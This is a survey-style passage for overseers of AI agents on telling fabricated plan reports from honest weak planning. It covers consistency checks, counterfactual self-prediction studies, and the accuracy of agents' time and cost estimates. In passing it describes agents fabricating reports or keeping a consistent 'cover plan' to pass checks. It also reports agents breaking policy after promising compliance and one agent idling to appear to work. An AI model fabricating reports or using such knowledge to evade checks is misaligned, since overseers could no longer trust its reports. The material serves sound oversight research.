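A stronger test is whether the finishing dates for the 2-day and 5-day reviews differ by two days, as they should. The difference between two single reports has a standard deviation of about one day (0.7 × √2), so an agent that gives the same date for both reviews misses the predicted gap by two standard deviations. If the overseer asks about each review in three fresh sessions and compares the averages, the standard deviation falls to about 0.6 days, and the same two-day miss is about three and a half standard deviations.

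These figures are rough because five baselines are too few to measure the variation precisely. Even if the variation follows a bell curve, an honest agent will miss by more than two estimated standard deviations about one time in nine, rather than the textbook one in twenty.

A tester can check the size of the shift at several points. Zheng and colleagues describe tests of tax software that compare how quickly the tax changes across several taxpayers, for instance under progressive tax brackets. The guide in the database plan has three days of slack, so reviews of 2, 3, 5 and 7 days should delay the finish by 0, 0, 2 and 4 days. An agent that hasn't worked out the schedule is unlikely to reproduce this pattern.

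The overseer should score each step as well as the finishing date. If an agent responds to the 5-day review by adding 10% to everything, its finishing date passes the check, but none of its four steps matches the prediction.

Finally, the overseer compares these failures with the failures under rewording. If an agent fails 6 of 30 binding changes and 5 of 30 rewordings, most of the failures probably have little to do with the constraints. If it fails 12 of the binding changes and 1 of the rewordings, the constraints are causing failures.

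As a stricter control on their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times. Random variation accounted for less than 20% of the serious inconsistencies they had found with reworded questions. The rest came from the models' sensitivity to wording, so an overseer should use both identical and reworded requests.

### How often models fail with nothing to hide

Even a very capable system can be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person, rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, which can't affect who should win. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Letting it search eight times as much reduced the failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Nobody would suspect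 a chess engine of hiding its plans, so these failures just mean that Leela misjudged at least one of the two boards.

GPT-4, a language model from 2023, was much less consistent when forecasting. Fluri and colleagues counted a violation as serious if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For quantities that can only move one way over time, such as a world record, 16.0% of GPT-4's forecasts were seriously inconsistent. For Bayes' rule, which requires four probabilities to fit together, the figure was 58.8%.

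An older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, did better at deciding bail from a short list of facts. Even so, in 78 of 1,560 cases (5%) it refused bail to a suspect but would have granted it if the suspect's record had been worse.

Newer models show a similar gap between simple and complex checks. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on the rule that two events can't both happen more often than either one does, and the models broke it 0–10% of the time. They did much worse when successive pieces of evidence should have moved an estimate steadily up or down. Cho and Koshiyama report reversals in 27–47% of cases across models and languages, and in 28–33% of cases in English. The 47% came from Gemini 3 Flash in Japanese.

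They suggest that training has corrected one-step errors more than errors over a sequence of steps. If the same is true of plans, an honest agent may well report inconsistent plans when the overseer tries a series of deadlines.

Paleka and colleagues offer the best evidence that inconsistency usually reflects a lack of skill. Across the forecasters they tested, the more consistent ones were generally more accurate. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation with accuracy was as high as 0.92. However, the sample of forecasters was small, and results on some checks had almost no relationship with accuracy. Better models may also be better at both consistency and accuracy. Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks that compared an event with its opposite.

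Rewording alone causes many failures. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* covers 19 science and mathematics problems, each in eight versions. Depending on the model, between 27.0% and 79.6% of answers kept a stable score. These figures understate the effect of rewording because one of the eight versions is the original text, but they also include some effect of changed meaning because the contrast version doesn't strictly preserve it. The score also measures how closely an answer's text resembles a reference solution, so a correct answer in different words could lose points.

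*ReliabilityBench* avoids that difficulty by checking what the agent achieved. The success rate of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when the instructions included rewordings, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections.

The largest set of tests comes from language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automatically alters the inputs and compares the answers. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 tests with this tool on three older models. The failure rate averaged 18% but reached 80% for individual rules, so an overseer can't take a single rate of honest failures from another kind of task.

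Models find added constraints harder to handle than rewording. Huang and colleagues gave models puzzles about stacking blocks or finding a coin in a house, and a program verified each plan. Adding a one-sentence constraint often halved the share of correct plans. For Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, the share dropped by around 30%. Some plans ignored the new constraint, and others included moves that the puzzle didn't allow.

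*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 307 household tasks, revealing each constraint only when a model's plan broke it. A model asked to remove wrinkles from a suit might learn that there is no iron, and then that the user dislikes tools that get very hot. GPT-5 did best, with a successful final plan in 67.75% of tasks. Success rates fell as the number of constraints grew.

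The models often broke constraints already revealed to them. About 18% of attempts ended early because a model had done this twice in a row without uncovering a new one. Forgetting was only part of the problem. When Liu and colleagues repeated every known constraint at each turn, more plans obeyed them, but overall success rose by less than 3% for three of the four models tested. Many plans that obeyed the constraints would not have completed the task.

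When the researchers told models about the remaining faults in a plan, the models fixed some of them but often broke constraints they had previously met. An overseer who presents several changes in one conversation should expect honest agents to break earlier constraints too.

None of these studies found signs of deceit. Newer models now outperform all the ones they tested, so the reported rates are probably too high for the best current agents. An overseer should measure the rate for the agent in use, ideally on jobs with a known good plan.

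### What a single failure is worth

Suppose 5% of an agent's plan reports are fabricated, and 60% of fabricated reports and 20% of honest ones fail the check. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones for plan reports.

Out of 1,000 reports, 50 are fabricated and 950 are honest. The check fails 30 of the fabricated reports and 190 of the honest ones, so only 30 of the 220 failures, or about 14%, are fabrications. A failure nearly triples the chance of fabrication from the initial 5%, but the report is still much more likely to be honest. A pass lowers the chance to about 2.6%.

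The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds that the report is fabricated start at 1 to 19. A failure is three times as likely for a fabricated report as for an honest one (60% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by 3, giving 3 to 19. Three independent failures multiply the starting odds by 27, giving 27 to 19, or about a 59% chance that the report is fabricated.

It matters here that the checks are assumed to be independent, meaning that once we know whether a report is honest or fabricated, one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. This is rarely true, because a weak planner tends to fail every check for the same reason. An agent that can't keep track of which steps run at the same time will misjudge the 2-day review, the 5-day review and the tighter deadline.

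Suppose one honest report in five comes from weak planning and fails each check 70% of the time, while the rest fail 7.5% of the time. Honest reports still fail 20% of the time on average, so a single failure still puts the chance of fabrication at about 14%. But about 6.9% of honest reports fail three checks in a row, compared with 0.8% if failures were independent. Even if fabricated reports still fail independently, three failures also leave the chance of fabrication at about 14%, so the extra checks mostly help the overseer find weak planners.

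| Assumption about honest reports | Chance of fabrication after one failure | After three failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 14% | 59% |
| One in five comes from weak planning | 14% | 14% |
| One in five fails every check, and the rest never fail | 14% | 5% |

In the last row, three failures are weaker evidence of fabrication than one. A fabricated report fails all three checks only about 22% of the time, so three failures look more like very poor planning.

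Some evidence suggests that failures cluster by model. Cho and Koshiyama found that each model's rate of reversals was fairly stable across ten languages, and describe this rate as a property of the model. Translating a test therefore wouldn't provide much independent evidence. *ReliabilityBench* also notes that repeated runs of an agent are often not independent.

Reducing failures among honest reports can help more than adding checks. If the overseer could cut the honest failure rate from 20% to 5%, for example by fixing ambiguous instructions and averaging over several sessions, one failure would raise the chance that a report was fabricated to about 39%. This assumes that fabricated reports would still fail 60% of the time, though averaging might also help some of them pass.

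### Telling fabrication from weak planning

How a report fails can be more informative than how often it fails. No published study has measured how often known fabrications produce each pattern of failure, so the interpretations below are based partly on studies of honest mistakes and partly on reasoning.

| Pattern | More likely reading | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails rewordings as often as real changes | Unstable reports, whatever their cause | Fairly firmly |
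| The agent meets a new constraint but breaks an old one | Weak planning | Moderately |
| Failures increase as constraints accumulate | Weak planning | Moderately |
| A constraint leads to a cheaper plan by a better method | A poor search the first time | Moderately |
| Every step changes by the same proportion, whatever the constraint | Fabrication | Weakly |
| The agent handles similar jobs well but repeatedly fails on this one | Fabrication, or something to hide | Moderately, if the jobs really are similar |

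Breaking an old constraint while meeting a new one suggests weak planning, because Liu and colleagues often saw models do this. But a fabricated report might contain the same mistake. Impossible jobs are of limited use for telling weak planning from fabrication. An agent that reports a tidy plan for one may have made it up, but Huang and colleagues also found models inventing plans when they were apparently trying to solve the puzzle.

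A uniform increase is only weak evidence of fabrication, because an honest agent might add a safety margin to every step when the job becomes less certain. If the overseer asks for margins on a separate line and the steps still increase uniformly, the evidence is stronger.

The comparison with similar jobs is probably the most useful, because it shows whether the agent is capable of this kind of planning. If the agent correctly traces delays through ten other four-step plans but gets the database plan wrong in several fresh sessions, poor planning doesn't explain the failures well, although this job may be harder in some way the overseer has missed. An agent with a cover plan may not fail, since it could work out the cover plan properly and keep its answers consistent.

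The overseer can also tell the agent to work out the schedule step by step and report again. If the new report passes checks that the first one failed, the agent was able to do the planning and probably hadn't done it the first time. The agent may have fabricated the first report, or it may have been honest but rushed. If the report barely improves, weak planning is the better explanation.

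## Do models' answers to "what if" questions match what they then do?

The checks so far compare one plan report with another, but an overseer who asks "What would you do if the deadline were 10 days?" also wants to know whether the agent would do what it says. Researchers have mostly studied this with short tasks, such as diagnosing a patient from a few facts, because they can change the facts and see how the model's answer changes. Their results seem to conflict, because a model's explanation of one decision often helps another model predict similar decisions, but a model's description of how it usually behaves is almost useless for predicting what it does.

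### Where the method comes from

When researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, it answered yes. It explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, use this example to introduce a test of counterfactual simulatability for written explanations. To measure how well an explanation supports predictions, they generate altered questions and keep only those whose answers a reader can infer from it. They then calculate two scores from the questions that remain:

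- *Precision* is the share of these questions for which the model's real answer matches the one the reader inferred.
- *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions, so it is higher when the explanation covers more varied cases.

Suppose the agent in the database example explains that the switch-over has to wait for both the build and the staff guide. The overseer can then predict how the plan should change if either step is delayed. If the agent's new reports match these predictions in eight cases out of ten, the explanation's precision is 0.8. The explanation "The guide takes two days because it is short" might be just as precise, but its generality is lower because it supports fewer predictions.

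Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers. To check that the score could detect a bad explanation, they made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation, so an overseer can't pick out the precise explanations by how sensible they sound.

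The 80% figure is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well readers would have done without the explanation. If a model gives the same answer to the original and the altered question 80% of the time, a reader who always repeats the original answer will also be right 80% of the time.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues changed a model's input until its answer changed, then checked whether its explanation mentioned the change. In one task, the model had to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence described a man in a black suit, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model correctly answered "neither". When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit," the model reasonably switched to "contradiction",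 but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't include the word "blue".

Atanasova and colleagues trained a program to search for such words, and also tried inserting random ones. In the worst set-up on each of three datasets, 37%, 52% and 59% of test cases failed in this way. They warn against treating these as overall rates of unfaithful explanation, partly because the figures depend on how well the search works. The models were tiny by current standards.

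An overseer can apply the same test to plan reports. If a 5-day legal review moves the finish from day 12 to day 14, the agent should name the review when it explains the delay. If it blames the data cleaning instead, its explanation is wrong. A correct explanation is weaker evidence, because any agent can mention a review that appears in its instructions.

### Asking what would change the answer

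Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can identify what would change their answers. In one task, a model is given a person's age and education and predicts whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The task has only 1,920 combinations of age and education, so the researchers had each model judge all of them to find every point where its answer switches.

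The researchers first asked each model to change a person's details so that the model's own prediction would flip, with no limit on the size of the change. The seven models succeeded in 97% of cases on average but changed far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, succeeded every time in all three tasks. It overshot by 16% of the full range of the data in the income task, 42% in a task about house prices and 50% in one about heart disease. When o3 had to change a house's details so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it often chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors.

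The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. The models made changes that were too small, and their average success rate in the income task fell to 36%. Across the three tasks, the models found the exact minimum about 15% of the time. More capable models weren't clearly better, although all seven are now old.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out the simple explanations that the models' answers were too unstable to predict or that the models couldn't compare the sizes of changes. When they reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording. In a separate test of comparing sizes, o3 picked the smallest of four changes in all 1,000 trials. A more likely cause is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of one model's written reasoning, it never checked whether a change would flip its own answer.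 Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

For the database plan, the equivalent question is "What is the latest deadline that would make you change your plan?" The useful answer is 11 days, because the plan takes 12 days and so already meets a 12-day deadline. An answer of one day would be useless, even though a one-day deadline would certainly change the plan.

Yes/no questions can be even less informative. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave models questions that contained a hint, such as the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. They chose cases where the model had agreed with the hint, and asked it whether it would have answered differently without the hint. They also ran each question again without the hint, which showed that the hint had changed the answer in exactly half of the cases.

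Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered yes at least 99% of the time, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always answered no. It never answered yes on the personal disputes, and it did so on only 19% of the exam questions where the hint had mattered.

Both models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less accurate. But the conversations did contain evidence of whether the hint had mattered. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations as an outside observer, recognised between 32% and 75% of the cases where it had, and wrongly flagged 3–12% of the others. Training on tens of thousands of similar questions also improved both Qwen models' answers.

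An agent that always answers "yes, my plan would change" will be right about every binding constraint, so an overseer who asks yes/no questions should also ask about non-binding constraints.

### Asking how the model usually behaves

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their habits. One of their nine evaluations measures how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back. The rate varies by subject, so a model that knew its habits could predict in which subjects it abandons its answers most often. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would not do so in any subject.

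The other evaluations covered behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure and breaking policy while working as an agent. Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 model entries, six of which were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

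| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
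| The average of other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself didn't. The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so the two questions were about equally good. Models' answers about themselves matched other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them.

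On some evaluations, the models behaved so similarly that there was little self-knowledge to test. But on the two that measured how agents break policy, most of the predictable variation was specific to each model. Even when the models were shown the start of the task, their predictions on these two evaluations had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22 with their behaviour. These evaluations are among the closest to an agent carrying out a plan, but they are also harder to forecast, because a long task can develop in ways that its opening doesn't reveal.

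On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description gave rates 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the main results, so it is more exploratory than the rest. Still, an overseer who wants to know how likely an agent is to cut corners may get a better answer by asking about agents in general.

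The strongest models didn't describe themselves noticeably better than the smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

Promises may be no more useful than forecasts. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents running on three different models committed strongly to following their policy in every run, then broke it under pressure in 2.9–6.2% of runs, depending on the model. Because the agents made the promise every time, it couldn't help predict which runs would go wrong. More specific questions, such as what the policy requires in a particular situation, might have worked better, but the researchers didn't try them.

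### When explanations help

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested how much a model's explanation helps others predict its answers. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then guesses how the first will judge another patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once after seeing only the first model's answer, and again after also seeing the explanation. The guess without the explanation is a baseline that earlier work lacked.

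The group tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Explanations made every model easier to predict, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

A predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, so the researchers also divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If a₀ is the accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

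(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

For example, a rise in accuracy from 75% to 82% gives a score of 0.07/0.25, or 28%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. With the best explanations, the predictors made about a third fewer mistakes.

Some of the remaining mistakes are unavoidable, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For one model that scored about 36%, the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor could have reached only 78%.

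Some explanations made predictions worse. In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that the groups were the same size, so it would follow the principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the two groups, it swerved into the men.

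A model's explanations seem to help people predict its answers less than they help AI judges. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made small changes to yes/no questions, such as replacing "all" with "some" or "car" with "sports car". They then asked AI judges and human volunteers to predict a model's new answers, with and without its explanation of the original one. On average, explanations raised a strong judge's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker judge's by about 30. The weaker judge's gain may partly reflect more frequent guessing rather than better predictions, because judges could decline to guess and this one scored only 40.5% on one set of yes/no questions before it saw the explanations.

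The 28 volunteers' scores rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could be chance. Their confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some got stuck when the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. One had read that something was possible "if all conditions align" and couldn't tell what the model would answer once a condition was different. Changing an AI's instructions also changes the conditions, so an overseer may have the same trouble with an explanation of the baseline report.

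Having the model reason before it answers may help. A later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), used pairs of questions about the same passage of text. Reasoning that the model wrote before its first answer made a judge 18–24 percentage points better at predicting its second answer. Explanations written after the first answer added only about 3–4 points. The earlier study found no such difference, so the advantage may depend on the task.

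Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave models ethical dilemmas and asked them to predict, without reasoning first, what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its eventual choices more closely than its immediate answers did. Across several kinds of task, models also predicted their own output better, on average, than other models did.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's separate answers are consistent. For example, they might ask how likely a patient is to have kidney disease and then, in a separate prompt, whether to test that patient. They reduced each model's probability answers to one number per case and used it to predict the model's decisions. For highly capable models, this number ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.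 Weaker models did much worse. A strong model's stated probabilities therefore seem to predict its decisions fairly well, at least when those decisions are also written answers.

### Why the results differ

The studies test different kinds of prediction. Suppose an agent skips the final test in 30 out of 100 jobs, usually because the deadline is tight. If it explains this after one job, an observer can predict that it will run the test when there is more time. But to predict the 30% figure, the agent would have to know how often its deadlines are tight and how it reacts each time, which no single session can show. Similarly, Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's internal processing of a prompt may represent how it will answer that prompt, but does not represent how often the model does something across many prompts.

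The baselines differ too. Mayne, Kang and colleagues mainly compare an explanation with no explanation, while Blandfort and Pawar compare a model's account of itself with accounts that aren't about that model. Mayne and colleagues also made a similar comparison, replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The borrowed explanations scored 28–33%, against 30–36% for the models' own, so the borrowed ones provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

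The second study by Hong and Roth found a similar result. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24 percentage points and of other models' answers by 18. Explanations seem to help mainly because they are sensible accounts of the task that another model could also have written.

Researchers still disagree about what explains the remainder. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to self-knowledge that an outside observer lacks. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such an advantage by training two small models on identical records of how one of them behaved. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review, adds that a model might report its preferences accurately by recalling a stored fact about itself, without observing how it makes a decision.

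If an agent behaves like most others, an overseer may not care where its accurate answers come from. But an explanation that would suit any agent will be wrong about an unusual one, such as the agent with a cover plan that the overseer wants to catch.

It also matters whether the model has already made a decision. In the positive studies of explanations, the model had decided and explained why, so the predictor had something specific to work from. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models often had only a description of a situation. But a past decision isn't enough, since the models in the decision-boundary study had made one and still couldn't locate the point where they would switch. An observer who knows roughly how much age matters to a model can predict how it will judge a slightly older patient, but finding the exact age at which the answer flips requires much more precision.

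### Which results apply to a changed plan

Asking an agent about a changed plan has a lot in common with the setup in the positive studies. The agent has already produced a plan and can explain it, and the overseer changes one thing. Unlike with a diagnosis, the agent can often work out the answer from what it has written. For example, it can calculate from its own steps that a legal review of up to three days won't delay the database move, whereas the models in the income task had no formula to consult.

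This comparison holds only if the overseer is predicting another plan report. If the overseer wants to know what the agent will do, the less encouraging results are more relevant. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) stresses how much a described situation differs from the one an agent meets. The question "What would you do if the import failed?" describes the failure in one sentence, but during the job the agent might see a long error log, a half-filled database and a tool that has stopped responding.

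The question can also prompt thinking that wouldn't otherwise happen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a similar gap in how models reason about other people's beliefs. One possibility it raises is that models have the ability but don't use it unless something prompts them to. An agent might likewise give a careful answer about a tight budget when the overseer asks, then spend freely because nothing in the job reminds it to check. (Costs and finishing times add a separate source of error, since an agent can predict its actions correctly and still misjudge how long they will take.)

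The wording of the question makes a difference as well:

| Question to the agent | Likely problem | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Would your plan change if the deadline were 10 days?" | The agent may give the same answer whatever the change | Ask for the whole new plan |
| "What is the latest deadline that would make you change your plan?" | The agent may name one that is much too early, or one that changes nothing | Try the deadline it names in a fresh session |
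| "How often do you go over budget?" | The answer may describe AI agents in general, with a flattering bias | Look at records of its past jobs |
| "Will you follow this plan?" | Nearly every agent will say yes | Compare the plan with the execution record |

None of the positive studies gave a model a reason to mislead. Mayne, Kang and colleagues say it is unknown whether explanations remain as informative when a model has such a reason. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting when a model described itself badly.

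An overseer can adapt the positive studies' method to plan reports. A second model reads the baseline report and an instruction change, then predicts which steps and dates the agent will give in its new report. It predicts again after reading the agent's explanation of the baseline. If it gets 12 out of 20 new reports right without the explanation and 16 with it, the score is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 50%, although with only 20 cases the improvement could be luck. The agent should write each new report in a fresh session, without its earlier explanation in view.

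The overseer can then repeat the test with a different model's explanation of the same plan. If that explanation helps just as much, the agent's own explanation may describe the job well, but the overseer hasn't learned anything from it about how this agent in particular plans.

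## How accurate are the costs and timelines that agents report?

In recent tests, agents usually overestimated how long they would work and underestimated how much text they would process, which is what users pay for. The errors were often large, and the agents had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so a wrong estimate is weak evidence that an agent fabricated its report. An overseer may learn more from how the estimate changes when the instructions change, provided the agent's error stays about the same across reports.

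### Estimates of time

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, such as fixing a bug or writing a haiku, and then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their estimates were not reliably related to the real times. Garikaparthi's explanation is that models have read a lot about how long tasks take people but can't observe their own speed.

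Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. The models were right nearly every time on random pairs, where one task often took two to four times as long as the other. A harder test included 11 pairs in which the task that looked more difficult was quicker. In one pair, a standard beginner's programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, a simpler task, took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 got only two of the 11 right, so it was probably judging by apparent difficulty. The sample is small, and four of the pairs were especially hard to judge because their times differed by less than a second.

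*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 longer tasks, including software engineering, web research and document editing. It asked each agent how many minutes a task would take, then ran the task in a separate session with no time limit.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too long | Median forecast | Median real time | Average bias | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
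| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 times too long | Factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 times too long | Factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 times too long | Factor of 3.8 |

The last two columns differ because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average bias but not in the typical miss. An agent that forecast 5 minutes for one 10-minute task and 20 minutes for another would have no average bias but a typical miss of a factor of 2.

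The wording of the question also affects the answer. In a preliminary study with Sol and an earlier Fable model, replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by 7–11%. Asking about a skilled human professional instead of the agent made them three to four times longer. Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, software that runs Lua programs, would take 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person.

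The "12 days" in the database report is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean a contractor's working days or the agent's running time, and the agent might read the question differently the second time. In every request, the overseer should specify whose time to count.

Letting the agent look into the job first may not improve its forecasts much. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave Sol the documentation for a program it had to rebuild, and then let it explore the program, its forecasts, which were already too long, got longer.

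### Estimates of cost

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could predict their own token use on 500 real software problems. Each agent could inspect the code and run commands before giving its estimate. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low.

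One likely reason is that an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the user pays repeatedly for a file that the agent opened early on. The models underestimated the amount of this input text most severely. Their predictions stayed within a narrow range even when the real figures were in the millions.

Estimating can also use many tokens. Two older Claude models used more than twice as many tokens to estimate the job as to do it, although GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

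*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same optimism in all 20 combinations of five models and four kinds of task. In one task, the agent ran a simulated warehouse and had to predict how much money, time and storage space it would use, with spending given in dollars. The models gave a range for what they still had to spend, but even in the best combination, the range contained the true figure only about half of the time. The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

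Whether an agent estimates too high or too low therefore seems to depend on what it is estimating. An agent that multiplies its expected days of work by a daily rate may overstate the cost, while one that adds up its expected tokens may understate it. This is another reason to ask for both costs on the same basis.

Predicting these costs in advance is hard for anyone. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a statistical model on records of earlier runs and compared it with the agents' own estimates. Before GPT-5.4 started on a software problem, the average errors were:

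| Source of the estimate | Average error |
|---|---|
| The agent, after inspecting the job | 152,000 tokens |
| The trained predictor | 144,000 tokens |
| The median of past tasks, whatever the job | 179,000 tokens |

A typical run used roughly 250,000–310,000 tokens, so all three errors are large. The agent's inspection reduced the error by only about 15% compared with giving the same figure every time. A fabricated estimate based on a general idea of what such jobs require might therefore be nearly as accurate as an honest one.

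The trained predictor did much better once the work was under way. After each step, it predicted how many more tokens the task would use with an average error of 80,000, against 126,000 for the agent. Across all the models and tasks, its forecasts before the start were on average 2.2% worse than those of the best of four other methods, but 27.8% better when it updated them during the run. Much of the token use seems to depend on what the agent finds along the way, which no plan report can include.

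Agents tend to give ranges that are too narrow to reflect this uncertainty. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for ranges that should contain the true total 90% of the time, the ranges agents gave before starting contained it only 52.7% of the time. The trained predictor's ranges were about twice as wide and contained it 82.0% of the time.

### How much the same job varies

Even a perfect estimate of an agent's usual token use would often be wrong for a particular run. Bai and colleagues had each agent attempt each problem four times. On average, an agent's highest token count on a problem was about twice its lowest, and in extreme cases it was 30 times as high. Using more tokens didn't reliably improve the results. In the runs with high token counts, agents often reopened and re-edited the same files.

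If the highest token use among four runs is twice the lowest, token use typically varies between runs by a factor of about 1.4. (This is one standard deviation, if token use follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.) If an instruction change should raise token use by 20%, the overseer would need execution records from nearly 30 runs under each set of instructions for that rise to equal two standard errors.

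Comparing plan reports avoids this problem because the agent doesn't have to do the job. The reports also vary randomly, but another report usually costs much less than another run.

### What happens when the instructions ask for more time

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested, in effect, how an instruction change affects agents' actual work. They gave each agent the same task in three fresh sessions and told it to work for the whole of a different set period in each, for example 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. An agent that follows the instruction exactly will work 16 times longer when the requested time is 16 times longer. Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times longer, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and GPT-6 Astra 12.1 times. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%.

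Fable mostly took as long as the task needed. It usually ran over the shortest times it was asked to work and stopped well before the end of the longest ones. When asked to work 16 times longer, it worked about 8.5 times longer on open-ended tasks, such as improving a program's score in a contest, and 1.6 times longer on the other tasks. Running Fable and Astra in each other's software changed the results only slightly, so the difference between them comes mostly from the models.

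An overseer who expected a sixteenfold shift would mark Fable as failing on most tasks, even though it seems to have finished the job and stopped. The overseer's prediction has to account for whether extra time would help with the task.

Astra came much closer to the requested times, but it didn't always work for the whole run. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify from transcripts, it appeared to finish and then deliberately slept until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Fable sometimes filled time too. On one science question, it had an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock.

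The extra time usually did not improve the agents' scores. For nearly two-thirds of the tasks, scores were the same under the longest request as under the shortest, and they rose for only about a quarter. Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, so these averages are more reliable than the result for any single task.

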